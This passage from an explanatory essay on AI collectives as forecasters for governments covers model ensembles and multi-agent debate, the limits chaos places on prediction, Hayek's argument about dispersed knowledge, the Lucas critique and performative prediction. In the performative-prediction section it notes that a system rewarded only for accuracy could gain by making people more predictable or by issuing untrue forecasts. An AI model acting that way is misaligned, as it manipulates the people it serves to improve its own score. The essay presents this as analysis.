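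The measure is rough, because two sound solutions to the same problem will use much of the same language, and a second conversion method gave a somewhat different result. When Patel gave more weight to the most distinctive copy, accuracy changed no more than it did between repeated runs of the same test. Choi and colleagues got a more encouraging result in medicine, where a vote among copies given roles such as doctor and psychologist scored 82.4%, compared with 79.4% for copies without roles. Roles made almost no difference on maths problems.

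Using different models helps more. In the Fermi study, the correlation between answers was 0.59 for different models and 0.91 for the same model, which makes thirty answers worth about 1.7 independent ones instead of 1.1. Teams of five different models with similar accuracy made errors 6.6% smaller than teams of copies of those models. But none of the 4,928 mixed teams was significantly better than a team made only of the most accurate model. Across mixtures of five, a team's error depended almost entirely on how accurate its members were and hardly at all on how similar their errors were. These models varied a lot in ability, so diversity might matter more among systems that are equally good.

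Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, used past questions to learn how much weight to give each model. He collected forecasts from 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 254 yes-or-no questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. So that the models could not have remembered the outcomes, he tested the methods on the 94 questions that resolved after every model's training data had ended. The models' simple average had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 that anyone could get by always saying 50%. The learned weights lowered the score to 0.241, which was better than any single model's.

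The largest weights tended to go to models whose errors were unlike the others', rather than to the most accurate models. Nine of the fifteen models had negative weights, so when one of them raised its forecast, the combined forecast went down. Even an inaccurate model is useful if its errors are predictable and differ from those of the other models.

But 0.241 is barely better than always saying 50%, and part of the improvement may come from caution. Douven found a formula using two of the models that scored 0.243, and it can never give a probability below 27% or above 73%. Avoiding extreme forecasts helps any group that tends to be overconfident. The weighted forecasts were also somewhat better at ranking likely events above unlikely ones, so caution probably doesn't explain all of the improvement.

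The human traders were much better forecasters as a collective. Douven compared each model with the market price on the date when that model's training data ended, and the models' Brier scores, which measure forecast error, were 1.6 to 2.6 times as high as the market's. The models had to answer from memory, whereas people in a market can search for evidence. Learning weights also requires many earlier questions with known answers, which a government facing a new kind of emergency doesn't have.

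### What discussion adds

In a multi-agent debate, several AI agents, usually copies of one model, first answer a question separately. Each agent then reads the others' answers and may revise its own. After a few rounds, they vote. The debate is meant to help an agent notice a mistake in its reasoning when it sees a better answer.

Most of the apparent benefit of debate in experiments by Choi and colleagues came from asking five copies of a model instead of one. They separated the effect of debate from that of voting by also counting the votes agents would have cast before any discussion. Across seven tests, one copy of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.1%, five copies that debated averaged at most 73.8%, and five that voted without discussion averaged 76.9%. For a small Llama model, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. A larger Qwen model did about equally well whether its copies debated or only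 voted.

One model of debate between AI agents treats an agent's confidence as a set of counters. Suppose an agent has six counters for the right answer and four for a wrong one, so it gives the right answer 60% of the time. It reads the answers of five agents with the same accuracy and adds one counter for each answer. On average, it adds three for the right answer and two for the wrong one, which gives nine out of fifteen, or 60% again. A single debate may move the agent towards the truth or away from it, but its average accuracy stays the same. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

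Discussion can even make the group less accurate, because the agents' errors stop being independent. If five agents are each right 60% of the time and their errors on a question are independent, the majority is right 68% of the time. If they then talk until they all agree, and the average agent is no more accurate than before, the group is right only 60% of the time. Something like this may have happened with the arithmetic problems. Five copies of Qwen that voted without talking were right 99% of the time, but after three rounds of open debate the group was right only 67% of the time, much less often than a single copy. When one agent combined the others' answers, the group was right on fewer than half of the problems after two rounds.

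The counter model assumes that agents respond to how many others hold a view rather than how good their reasons are. If a sound argument persuades more often than a bad one, debate should improve accuracy. To see how much it could improve, Choi and colleagues made any agent that reached the right answer keep it for the rest of the debate. This raised the average score after five rounds from 70.8% to 82.9%, well above that of a simple vote. So without this rule, agents often reached the right answer and then abandoned it, or saw it and did not adopt it.

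This method works only if someone already knows the answer. Nudging agents towards the majority's view instead improved the debates, but they still did slightly worse than voting without debate. On medical questions, however, ordinary debate beat the vote by about two percentage points, whether or not the agents had roles.

On Fermi questions, discussion made AI systems agree more but hardly improved their accuracy. Fortuna and Bertalanič had five copies of each model discuss their answers for three rounds. Disagreement fell by 93%, and for most of the models, at least three of the five copies gave exactly the same number on at least half of the questions. The error they shared hardly changed. Debate and averaging together reduced error by 2.1% compared with a single agent, using fifteen times as much compute. Agents that revised their answers without seeing anyone else's improved just as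 much.

An official who sees five agents agree on a figure may trust it more, even if the agents only copied one another. Patel notes that a committee of near-duplicates can quickly reach a unanimous answer that is wrong. A government that uses debate should therefore keep the agents' first answers, because disagreement among them is a warning sign that may not appear in the final verdict.

These experiments don't show whether debate works better among strong models that know different things, because the agents were mostly copies of small models and had no documents to consult. Fortuna and Bertalanič tried debates among different models, but in about a third of those teams a software fault showed agents a misread version of a team member's answer, so they drew no conclusion. In the Colombian test, only one of the fifteen models correctly answered a question about job protection that depended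 on a 2024 Constitutional Court ruling. That model may have guessed, but if it knew the ruling, its answer would still lose a vote fourteen to one. A discussion could persuade the other models, provided that they could look up the ruling and confirm it.

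## How far ahead can any intelligence predict?

How far ahead any intelligence can predict depends on what it is predicting. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead, but no forecaster can say whether it will rain in a particular town on a particular afternoon two months from now. Even a collective of AI systems with no shared blind spots would face this problem, because the atmosphere magnifies tiny uncertainties that nobody can remove. Most estimates put the limit for day-to-day weather at two to three weeks, and AI has so far extended useful forecasts by about a day. Mathematicians have also proved that no predictor can be right about everything, but their proofs have little bearing on ordinary policy.

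### Why chaos sets a ceiling

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, responds to Laplace's idea of an intelligence that could calculate the whole future. It imagines a predictor with unlimited reasoning ability, memory and computing power, limited only by the laws of physics.

The argument starts from chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. Some uncertainty is always present because instruments have finite precision, calculations involve rounding, and outside forces disturb the system. Better equipment can reduce these errors, but quantum physics rules out perfect knowledge of where every particle is and how it is moving. Chaos can amplify even this atomic-scale uncertainty until it affects things people can see. After that, a detailed forecast is no better than a guess based on past averages,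 however intelligent the forecaster.

The argument is strong for weather but less certain for people, whom governments also need to predict. Heninger and Johnson say that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically or non-chaotically, and that nobody knows which is true of the whole brain. They think chaos probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, which is reasonable but unproven.

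### The horizon formula

If an initial error $\delta$ grows exponentially, its size after time $t$ is $\delta e^{\lambda t}$. The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches some limit $\Delta$. Solving for the time at which this happens gives

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta}$$

Here $T$ is the horizon, $\delta$ is the initial error, $\Delta$ is the largest error the user can tolerate, and $\lambda$ is the rate at which errors grow, known as the Lyapunov exponent. Errors double every $\ln 2/\lambda$, or about $0.69/\lambda$.

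Suppose temperature errors double every two days, so $\lambda$ is about 0.35 per day. A forecaster starts with an error of 0.05°C and can tolerate one of 3.2°C. The error reaches that size after six doublings, so the horizon is 12 days. If new instruments made the initial measurement a million times more accurate, the error would need about 20 more doublings, which would extend the horizon by only about 40 days, to 52. Another millionfold improvement would add about 40 more days.

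Heninger and Johnson call these logarithmic returns. They also point out that short-range weather forecasts seem to have improved linearly, and guess that this is because forecasters used exponentially more computing power on a problem that became exponentially harder.

### How real weather differs from the formula

The formula overestimates how far ahead we can predict because it assumes that errors of every size grow at the same rate. In the atmosphere, the smallest errors affect gusts and individual clouds, which change much faster than large storms, so these errors grow quickly and then spread to larger weather patterns. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that in physics-based simulations, the tiniest initial errors grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two. Each improvement in measurement therefore extends the forecast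 by less than the one before.

If this continues at ever smaller scales, the horizon has a fixed limit. Suppose the first halving of the initial error adds two days to the forecast, the next adds one day, the next half a day, and so on. Infinitely many halvings would add only four days in total. Under the simple formula, every halving would add two days.

Researchers disagree about how far ahead the weather can be predicted. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) reviews several estimates. In one, reducing today's errors in starting conditions tenfold would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. Simulations that start from almost perfect information give about 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 within them. Averaging many forecasts cancels some of the random error and may extend the limit to about 23 days.

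The formula also understates how far ahead some things can be predicted. It gives a single horizon, but large weather patterns stay predictable for longer than small ones, and slow changes in the ocean can make some seasons more predictable than others. A forecaster may be able to say that the winter will probably be wetter than usual without being able to say whether 14 February will be wet.

Vonich and Hakim challenge the two-week limit on weather forecasts. They adjusted the description of the starting weather given to GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, until its forecasts matched what happened in 2020. Errors at ten days fell by 86% on average. Forecasts of a standard measure of large-scale air pressure patterns were useful for 27.5 days and retained some skill for 33.

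But they found those starting conditions using up to 32 days of the weather that followed, which no real forecaster would have. When they used only the first 14 days, the benefit disappeared by about day 30. A good new forecast issued on day 14 would also last until about day 30. The adjusted starting conditions helped a different AI model much less, reducing its errors by at most 21%, so much of the adjustment probably compensated for GraphCast's faults.

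The experiment may also overstate how far ahead the weather can be predicted, because a forecast can look predictable for longer in a model like this than it would be in the real atmosphere. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that tiny errors grew far too slowly in AI weather models trained on standard data, and the version of GraphCast in the experiment was too coarse to represent features such as thunderstorms. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge that they don't know whether anyone could find such starting conditions in time to make a real forecast.

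### How far AI has moved the practical horizon

AI has made weather forecasts noticeably more accurate but has not extended their range much. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began issuing operational AI forecasts in 2025. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, the AI system's errors were 5% to 15% lower than those of the physics-based system for most variables, at ranges up to 15 days. If errors double every two days, a 15% reduction lets forecasts reach about half a day further with the same accuracy. For rainfall, ECMWF reports a gain of up to one day.

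Forecasts of tropical cyclones have improved similarly. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) claims that its WeatherNext model can give an extra day of warning. ETV Bharat's *How Google DeepMind's Open-Source WeatherNext AI Gives Forecasters An Extra Day* (2026) explains that the model's three-day forecasts are as reliable as older models' two-day forecasts. Google DeepMind compares this gain to a decade of ordinary progress in meteorology. An extra day to evacuate can save many lives, but it extends the forecast by only one day.

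Progress is slower for forecasts beyond two weeks. ECMWF says that predicting average conditions in weeks three and four is still very challenging. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) describes an AI model trained on more than 10,000 years of simulated weather because real records cover only a few decades. The model forecast weeks to months ahead about as well as ECMWF's existing system.

AI models can also produce realistic weather long after their forecasts stop matching the real weather. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine models for two simulated years. Some broke down, but one, Aurora, followed the normal cycle of the seasons throughout. Aurora even produced realistic weather when the researchers replaced its starting data with a picture of a cat. An official who saw only the resulting map might find it convincing, though it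 would contain no information about next month's weather.

The success of AI forecasting is also a reason not to declare limits too confidently. An earlier estimate implied that forecasting weather from past data alone would require about $10^{30}$ years of records, but today's models do it with about 40. Hassanzadeh and colleagues think one reason is that the models leave out small, fast-changing details and learn only their average effect on larger patterns. Forecasts from the version of Pangu-Weather that moves forward 24 hours at a time stayed useful for 9.3 days, compared with only 2.0 days for the version that moves one hour at a time. The old estimate applied to a particular method, and a better method made it irrelevant. The limits from chaos are harder to escape because they come from the atmosphere itself.

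### Processes with no shortcut

The only way to predict some processes may be to work through every step. The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram named this property computational irreducibility. By contrast, astronomers can use a formula to find a planet's position 1,000 years from now without calculating its position on every day in between.

Wolfram's best-known example is Rule 30, which starts with one black cell in a row of white cells. A fixed rule determines each cell's colour in the next row from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Nobody has found a general shortcut for predicting the colour of the centre cell after a million rows, or proved that none exists. In 1936, Alan Turing proved a related result, that no single program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop.

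If an economy were irreducible, no formula would give its exact state ten years ahead. But a computer with accurate data and rules could still predict that state by simulating each step faster than it happened. Irreducibility also concerns exact details, so rougher predictions may still be possible. For example, the centre column of Rule 30 seems to contain about as many black cells as white ones, so someone can estimate the proportion without knowing the next colour.

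### Why two predictors cannot fully predict each other

The physicist Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, proved that prediction has a limit because a predictor is part of the world it is predicting. This limit doesn't depend on chaos, quantum physics or the speed of computers.

His "inference device" has a setup, which includes its program, data and question, and a conclusion, which is yes or no. To infer something in his sense, the device must have a setup that guarantees the right answer to each relevant question. Every device fails on at least one question. For example, suppose we ask an AI system, "Will your answer to this question be no?" If it answers yes, it is wrong because it didn't answer no, and if it answers no, it is also wrong. More data would not help, nor would giving it the correct answer in advance, because its reply determines the correct answer.

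Wolpert's theorem about pairs applies this idea to two devices, A and B. It assumes that choosing a setup for one device does not restrict the choice for the other. Suppose each device could infer the other's conclusion. Then A would have a setup that guaranteed its answer matched B's, and B would have one that guaranteed its answer was the opposite of A's. Since neither choice restricts the other, someone could use both setups at once. The two answers would then have to be both the same and different, which is impossible. So at least one device cannot infer the other's conclusion.

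Suppose two governments in a trade dispute each ask their own AI system whether the other will impose a tariff, and the answer determines what each government does. If one wants to match its rival and the other wants to do the opposite, the two systems can't both be guaranteed to predict correctly, however intelligent they are.

Wolpert also proved a version that doesn't assume compatible setups. It uses a stronger kind of inference, in which one device can reproduce another's conclusion however that other device is set up. No two devices can do this to each other. His later *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) emphasises that these limits would hold even if current physics were wrong.

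### What the theorems do not show about policy

These theorems rule out a predictor that is guaranteed to answer every possible question correctly. A government needs answers to a much smaller set of questions, such as how many children will start school next year. Wolpert says that the limits are often irrelevant for this reason, and he proves that for any single function of the world, some device could infer it. His proof establishes only that such a device is logically possible, so it doesn't give us a way to build one that could forecast a recession.

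The theorems about guaranteed answers don't show that predictions will often be wrong. A system could fail on a question about its own answer and still be right on 99.9% of questions about school places. Two AI systems could usefully check each other's arithmetic even if neither can predict everything the other might say. The theorems matter more when a prediction affects what it predicts, as when people hear a forecast and change their behaviour.

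Chaos is a more practical obstacle to near-infallibility. Suppose the best possible forecast gives a 70% chance of a flood on each of 100 occasions. An authority that always predicts a flood will be wrong about 30 times, and no other method of answering yes or no will do better on average. Combining a thousand AI systems won't help, because they all face the same uncertainty. The authority can still give accurate probabilities and choose sensible precautions, but some of its evacuations will prove unnecessary.

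### Predicting statistics instead of events

A government often needs to know how frequently something happens more than when it will happen next. Engineers can decide how high to build a flood wall without knowing when the next flood will come. Heninger and Johnson accept that statistics can be predictable even when individual events are not, and that a superintelligence might be better than people at finding statistical patterns.

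They add that this does not always work. In some chaotic systems, the statistics themselves change unpredictably, so past frequencies are a poor guide. A system may also settle into one of several very different patterns depending on how it starts. AI weather models have particular trouble with extreme events unlike any in their training data, which are the events a government would most want reliable warning of.

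### Steering instead of forecasting

On the forum LessWrong, one commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay *superintelligence is not omniscience* replied that people deal with bad weather by preparing for whatever happens as well as by forecasting it. A good pinball player likewise tries to keep the ball where it is easy to control. Another suggested asking an AI system for plans that don't depend on unpredictable events. For example, a city could build drains that can cope with many different storms.

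Regular correction greatly reduces the need for foresight. Suppose a policy's error doubles every two days, as in the temperature example. If officials can measure the error every two days and halve it, it will never exceed twice its initial size, and they need to predict only two days ahead each time. To stay within the same limit for 40 days without correction, they would have to start with an error about 500,000 times smaller.

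One commenter described chaotic systems as especially steerable because a tiny push can have a large effect. This is true in principle, and physicists have controlled chaotic systems in laboratories with small, repeated adjustments. But whoever steers must know which push to give, and other commenters pointed out that the control lasts only while the interventions continue. Other people may also push back, as when traders watch a government's attempts to steer a market and respond with their own moves.

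Steering therefore works best when officials see the effects of a decision quickly and can change course. A central bank can revise interest rates every few weeks. A government that chooses where to bury nuclear waste may not learn of a mistake for centuries, and it cannot easily move the waste afterwards. Such decisions may require a long forecast, and choosing cautiously may help more than using a more intelligent forecaster.

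### Room above human ability

Even if prediction has a limit, humans may be far from it. Another LessWrong commenter agreed that a superintelligence would not be omniscient, but did not think this was evidence that it couldn't greatly outperform people. He imagined an AI equivalent to 10 trillion unusually smart and conscientious humans, each working at 100 times normal speed. It still couldn't forecast the weather far in advance, but it could do an enormous amount of useful work.

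Heninger and Johnson agree that AI could far surpass people on many tasks, so the disagreement is mainly about which tasks matter most. Chaos doesn't stop an AI system from finding a contradiction in a tax law or designing a better vaccine. Even in weather forecasting, today's best forecasts probably still fall several days short of the limit set by chaos. A collective could be a far better adviser than any human and still be wrong about individual future events so often that a government would need to keep checking its predictions.

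## Could AI systems gather the knowledge a society holds and foresee its reactions?

AI systems could gather far more of a society's knowledge than any earlier government could, but probably not everything they would need to govern it. Some knowledge does not exist until people make a choice, and people often have reasons to misstate what they know. Foreseeing how people will react is a separate problem because people can hear a forecast and change their plans. A public forecast can still come true after they react, but sometimes any of several forecasts would come true if published, and the most accurate one may not lead to the best result.

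### Hayek's argument about dispersed knowledge

In 1920, the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist state could not run an economy efficiently. If the state owned every factory and mine, nobody would buy or sell them, so no market prices would show whether steel was more useful in a bridge or a tractor. In the 1930s, the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied that a planning board could set the prices. In Lange's version, the board would start with arbitrary prices, raise them when demand exceeded supply and lower them when supply exceeded demand.

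The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that no single mind ever has all the facts needed to find the best use of resources. He accepted that if one did, finding that use would be a matter of logic. Much useful knowledge is local and soon out of date, such as which machine is idle or which ship is sailing half empty. National statistics leave it out because they add together things that differ in location and quality. A ministry might know that the country has 10,000 tonnes of flour but not that the flour at one mill is damp.

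Hayek thought prices solved much of this problem. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and tens of thousands of people use less of it, though hardly any have heard of the mine. They only need to know that tin has become more expensive. Hayek concluded that people who know the local circumstances should make the decisions, using prices to fit their choices with everyone else's.

Tacit knowledge is especially hard to send to a central planner because people cannot fully put it into words. A nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse before she can say why. Other knowledge appears only when people act. Even residents don't know exactly how many of them will use a new tram line until it opens. Hayek later described competition as a way of discovering such facts.

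His argument is much stronger against letting an AI collective decide what every café should stock than against letting it set the limit for lead in drinking water. Setting that limit depends on scientific knowledge, which he conceded a well-chosen group of experts might be best placed to use. Prices also leave out some information. For example, the price of tin may not include the harm that a smelter's smoke does to its neighbours.

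### Lange's computer

In 1967, Lange gave a new reply to Hayek, arguing that a computer could solve the planners' equations in less than a second. He regarded the market as an old-fashioned computing device, and a poor one, because prices can swing up and down for a long time before they settle. But he did not want to abolish it, because he thought some economic problems might be too complex for any computer and that actual sales would have to confirm the computer's forecasts of demand for consumer goods.

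A faster computer solves only part of the problem. It could work out almost instantly how to distribute bread among 1,000 shops if it knew how many loaves each would sell at each price, but Hayek asked how the planners would learn those numbers.

Lange himself pointed out that the television industry created the demand for television sets. He meant this as a criticism of markets, because today's prices are a poor guide to investments that will change what people want. But it is also a problem for planners, who could not have measured the demand for television in advance. Entrepreneurs have to guess too, but many of them make different guesses and lose money when they are wrong, while a single plan commits everybody to one guess.

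### Can AI record what local people know?

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that sufficiently powerful AI would weaken Hayek's case. Such AI could turn tacit knowledge into data that a company can copy and send, for instance by learning from transcripts of experts at work or recordings of their eye movements. It could also let a central office process far more information.

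They support this with a model of an organisation such as a café chain, with a headquarters and two local managers. A manager who owns her café has a strong incentive to learn the neighbourhood's tastes, because that knowledge will still earn her money if she falls out with the chain. If only she can hold that knowledge, the model favours local ownership. If AI can transfer it to headquarters, central ownership is certain to be better when

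$$\lambda > 1+3\alpha$$

Here $\lambda$ is the factor by which the value of a manager's extra effort rises when headquarters coordinates the cafés, and $\alpha$ is the share of the uncoordinated value that she could obtain on her own. If $\alpha$ is 0.2, central ownership is better whenever coordination raises the value of her effort by more than 60%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership may also be better below that threshold.

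When there are $N$ similar cafés and headquarters can process information about only $K$ of them, the condition becomes

$$\lambda > \frac{N}{K}\left(1+\frac{N+1}{N-1}\alpha\right)$$

With 100 cafés and the same $\alpha$, central control is worthwhile only if $\lambda$ exceeds about 2.4 when headquarters can handle 50 cafés, but only about 1.2 when it can handle all of them. AI that increases $K$ therefore makes central control worthwhile in more cases.

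Some companies centralised such decisions long before today's AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a central computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers chose what each store would stock.

These cases show that local managers' knowledge is easier to replace than Hayek might have expected. They are weaker evidence that a government could plan a whole economy. Walmart buys goods at prices that other people's choices help to set, and it loses customers to competitors if it stocks the wrong things. A government that planned everything would have neither outside prices nor competitors.

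Central control may also reduce the amount of knowledge available to collect. If headquarters owns the café, the manager has less to gain from learning what her neighbours like. AI could record everything that managers know today and leave their successors with little reason to learn anything new. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge this effect on incentives. They also point out that AI may do badly in rare situations with little past data, though they expect this weakness to shrink. The weakness is serious for governments while it lasts, because many emergencies are rare.

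The economist Avi Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that AI could equally move power away from the centre. A café chain's headquarters also has tacit knowledge, for example about marketing and supply chains. If AI gave that knowledge to a café owner, she might no longer need the chain. Goldfarb also questions whether a model of a firm can support conclusions about command economies. I think that doubt is justified, and I agree with his main point that making knowledge easier to move does not determine whether it moves towards the centre or away from it.

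In the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, the economist Glen Weyl describes how factories under Japan's Kaizen system gave workers selected information about the wider production process, which helped them improve their own step. An AI collective could likewise pass knowledge outwards, for example by telling a town council what neighbouring towns plan to build and leaving the decision to the council.

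### Computing power, data and honesty

Lange's computer addressed the first obstacle to central planning, a shortage of computing power, and AI continues to reduce that shortage. Defenders of planning have kept working on this problem, and *Against Hayek* (Cockshott and Cottrell, 2007) considers whether computers can solve millions of planning equations. But computing power cannot supply facts that nobody has recorded.

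AI also improves access to data, though less completely. It can read old paper files, transcribe meetings and find patterns in sensor readings, but it cannot read records the law keeps private or observe choices people have not yet made, such as whether they will ride the tram line once it opens.

The hardest obstacle for AI to remove is that people have reasons to hide or misstate what they know. Suppose a ministry asks factories how much they can produce and uses the answers to set quotas. A factory that can make 100 tractors a month has a reason to say 80. An AI system might catch the lie by checking the factory's electricity use, but the factory could use AI to produce more convincing records. A household's claim about how much it values a new bus route is even harder to check, because there is no meter reading to compare it with.

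Better rules can sometimes make honesty worthwhile. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder pays only the second-highest bid, bidders do best to state what the item is worth to them, because their bid affects whether they win but not the price they pay. The rule encourages honesty however intelligent the auctioneer is. Such rules can fail if people expect the government to remember their answers. A factory that honestly reports 100 tractors this year may get a quota of 105 next year, and an AI system with a perfect memory would make that fear more reasonable.

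### The Lucas critique

Even complete records of the past may not reveal what a new policy will do. In 1976, the American economist Robert Lucas criticised the statistical models that governments used to compare policies. The models relied on past relationships, such as the one between inflation and unemployment. Those relationships depended on people's decisions, which in turn depended on the policies people expected. A new policy could therefore change the relationships used to predict its effects.

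Suppose unemployment is 5% when inflation matches what people expect, and falls by half a percentage point for each point that inflation exceeds expectations. People have long expected 2% inflation. If the government unexpectedly raises it to 6%, employers' prices rise faster than wages, so they hire more people, and unemployment falls to 3%. Workers soon expect 6% inflation and negotiate higher wages, so unemployment returns to 5% while inflation stays at 6%. Someone forecasting from past data would probably have expected unemployment to stay at 3% for as long as inflation was 6%.

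Lucas argued that success in short-term forecasting does not show that a model can evaluate policies. An AI collective could predict next month's unemployment very accurately under existing policy and still be wrong about the effect of a new one. More data from the old policy might increase its confidence without correcting the error.

Economists can still learn about the effects of policies despite this critique. They have since built models that include people's expectations, though they must assume how people form those expectations. Governments can also run trials, but these have limits. For example, if a trial gives 1,000 people a basic income for two years, they know that the payments will end, and the trial is too small to change rents or wages as a national scheme might.

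### Forecasts that change what they predict

Forecasts can also affect behaviour directly. A forecast of a traffic jam is self-defeating if drivers hear it and avoid the road, and a forecast of a bank failure may be self-fulfilling if depositors hear it and rush to withdraw their money. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that such reactions make accurate public economic forecasts generally impossible.

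Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, showed that a correct public forecast can exist despite them. Let $P$ be the published forecast and $R(P)$ the result after people react. A correct forecast $P^*$ satisfies

$$R(P^*) = P^*$$

Mathematicians call this a fixed point. When the forecast is a percentage, at least one fixed point must exist if small changes in the forecast never make the result jump. A forecast of 0% can't be too high and a forecast of 100% can't be too low, so some forecast from 0% to 100% must be exactly right.

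Suppose 70% of voters would turn out if nobody published a forecast. When people hear a forecast of high turnout, some decide that their vote is not needed, so that

$$R(P) = 90 - 0.5P$$

If officials publish a turnout forecast of 70%, only 55% vote. If they publish 55%, 62.5% vote. But if they publish 60%, 60% vote, and the forecast is correct.

The officials need to know in advance how voters will react in order to choose 60%. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that they must also know how far people will believe them. If half the voters ignored the forecast and turned out at 70% as before, a forecast of 60% would lead to a turnout of 65%, and the correct forecast would be 64%. In Palacio-Vera's model, people learn from forecast errors. Forecasters may then be able to make a correct forecast without knowing how many people believe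 it, if enough people tend to do the opposite of what they expect others to do.

There may also be no fixed point. If turnout is 70% whenever the forecast is below 60% and 50% whenever it is 60% or higher, no forecast can be correct. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved model economies, unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data.

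In other cases, more than one forecast would come true if announced. If an authority that everyone trusts forecasts that 2% of depositors will withdraw their savings tomorrow, the bank may have an ordinary day. If it forecasts 90%, enough people may panic to make the forecast true. The authority could claim a perfect record either way, even though the second forecast would have destroyed the bank.

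### Stable forecasts and optimal ones

Machine-learning researchers study this problem as performative prediction, in which a prediction affects the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges more interest to borrowers it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default.

Suppose a borrower has a 6% chance of defaulting at a low interest rate and a 12% chance at a high one. The bank charges the low rate if it forecasts 6% and the high rate if it forecasts 12%, so either forecast turns out to be right and the bank has no reason to change it. But the 6% forecast is better for the borrower, and its expected squared error is smaller because defaults are rarer at the low rate.

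Perdomo and colleagues define the difference precisely. Let $\theta$ be a model's settings, $D(\theta)$ the pattern of results after people react to that model, and $\ell$ the loss, a score for how bad each result is. A stable model satisfies

$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

It has the lowest expected loss on the results that it has itself produced. An optimal model satisfies

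$$\theta_{\text{optimal}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

This compares models by the results each would produce, so it accounts for how people would have behaved differently if given another forecast.

An optimal forecast does not have to be true. In a version of one of their examples, a coin's chance of heads is 70% plus a tenth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of about 72.2% is stable, because it makes the real chance 72.2% too. But a forecast of 75% has the smallest expected squared error, even though it makes the real chance only 72.5%. Exaggerating makes the coin more lopsided, and a lopsided coin is easier to predict. The gain in accuracy is tiny here, but a system that developers reward only for accuracy could have an incentive to make people more predictable.

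Developers can train a model to minimize something other than error, such as the number of heart attacks. The optimal forecast is then the one that leads to the fewest heart attacks, even if that forecast is wrong. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a disease forecast that prompts drastic public health measures and later looks mistaken because they worked. An authority that cared about its record for accuracy might hesitate to issue such a forecast.

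Retraining a model on the latest results can lead to a stable forecast if people's reactions are mild enough and the loss function has a suitable shape. In the turnout example, if officials kept publishing the last result as the next forecast, their forecasts would go from 70% to 55%, 62.5% and 58.75%, gradually approaching 60%. If each extra point in the forecast lowered turnout by 1.5 points instead of 0.5, the forecasts would move further from the stable forecast each time. Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on real data with simulated reactions, so their experiments do not show which pattern is more common among real citizens.

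Perdomo (2025) later proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that an algorithm can efficiently find forecasts that match results on average, even when reactions jump suddenly. The algorithm can choose forecasts at random. In the turnout example with no correct number, officials could publish a figure just below 60% half the time and just above 60% the other half. Turnout would average 60%, matching the average forecast, but each forecast would be wrong by about ten points. Perdomo shows that forecasts can pass demanding tests of calibration, the match between stated and actual frequencies, and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

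### When the governed have AI too

These examples assume that the forecaster understands people's reactions better than people understand the forecaster, which may not remain true. Goldfarb notes that 40% of American adults under 65 were already using generative AI by late 2024, and he expects more powerful systems to spread quickly too. Citizens and companies could then use AI to predict the government's actions and plan around them.

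Suppose customs officers can search one of two warehouses each night, and a smuggler uses one of them. If the smuggler's AI can predict which warehouse they will search, he will use the other. The officers' best response is to choose at random, which catches him half the time. A more intelligent AI system on either side would not change that rate, because there is no pattern to find. Wolpert's theorem that two devices cannot both be guaranteed to predict each other points to the same difficulty, but in this case randomness alone is enough to prevent prediction.

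The government can still stop the smuggling without predicting it. If a successful night earns the smuggler £1,000, getting caught costs him £3,000, and he is caught half the time, he will lose £1,000 a night on average. His intelligence makes him easier to govern in this case, because a capable smuggler will work this out and give up.

Predicting a whole population is harder. If a million people each had an AI adviser as capable as the government's own system, simulating all of their reasoning could take about a million times as much computing power as that system uses for itself. Less might be enough, because AI systems tend to give similar answers. If most people used the same model, the government could run a copy to predict the advice they would get. But the copy would lack information about their private circumstances, and people who wanted to be unpredictable could ignore the advice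 or choose at random.

Similar advice would also create new dangers. If a million depositors asked copies of the same model whether their bank was safe, they might all try to withdraw their money within minutes. A government could foresee that this might happen and still have no way of knowing which rumour would start the run.

Better AI makes people hard to predict mainly when they gain from surprising the government or one another. When they want the same thing, it can make them easier to predict. If a government announces that everyone will drive on the right from Monday, it can predict what drivers will do without modelling each one's mind, because every driver's AI adviser will recommend driving on the right.

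## Why might a very capable governor keep making the same mistake?

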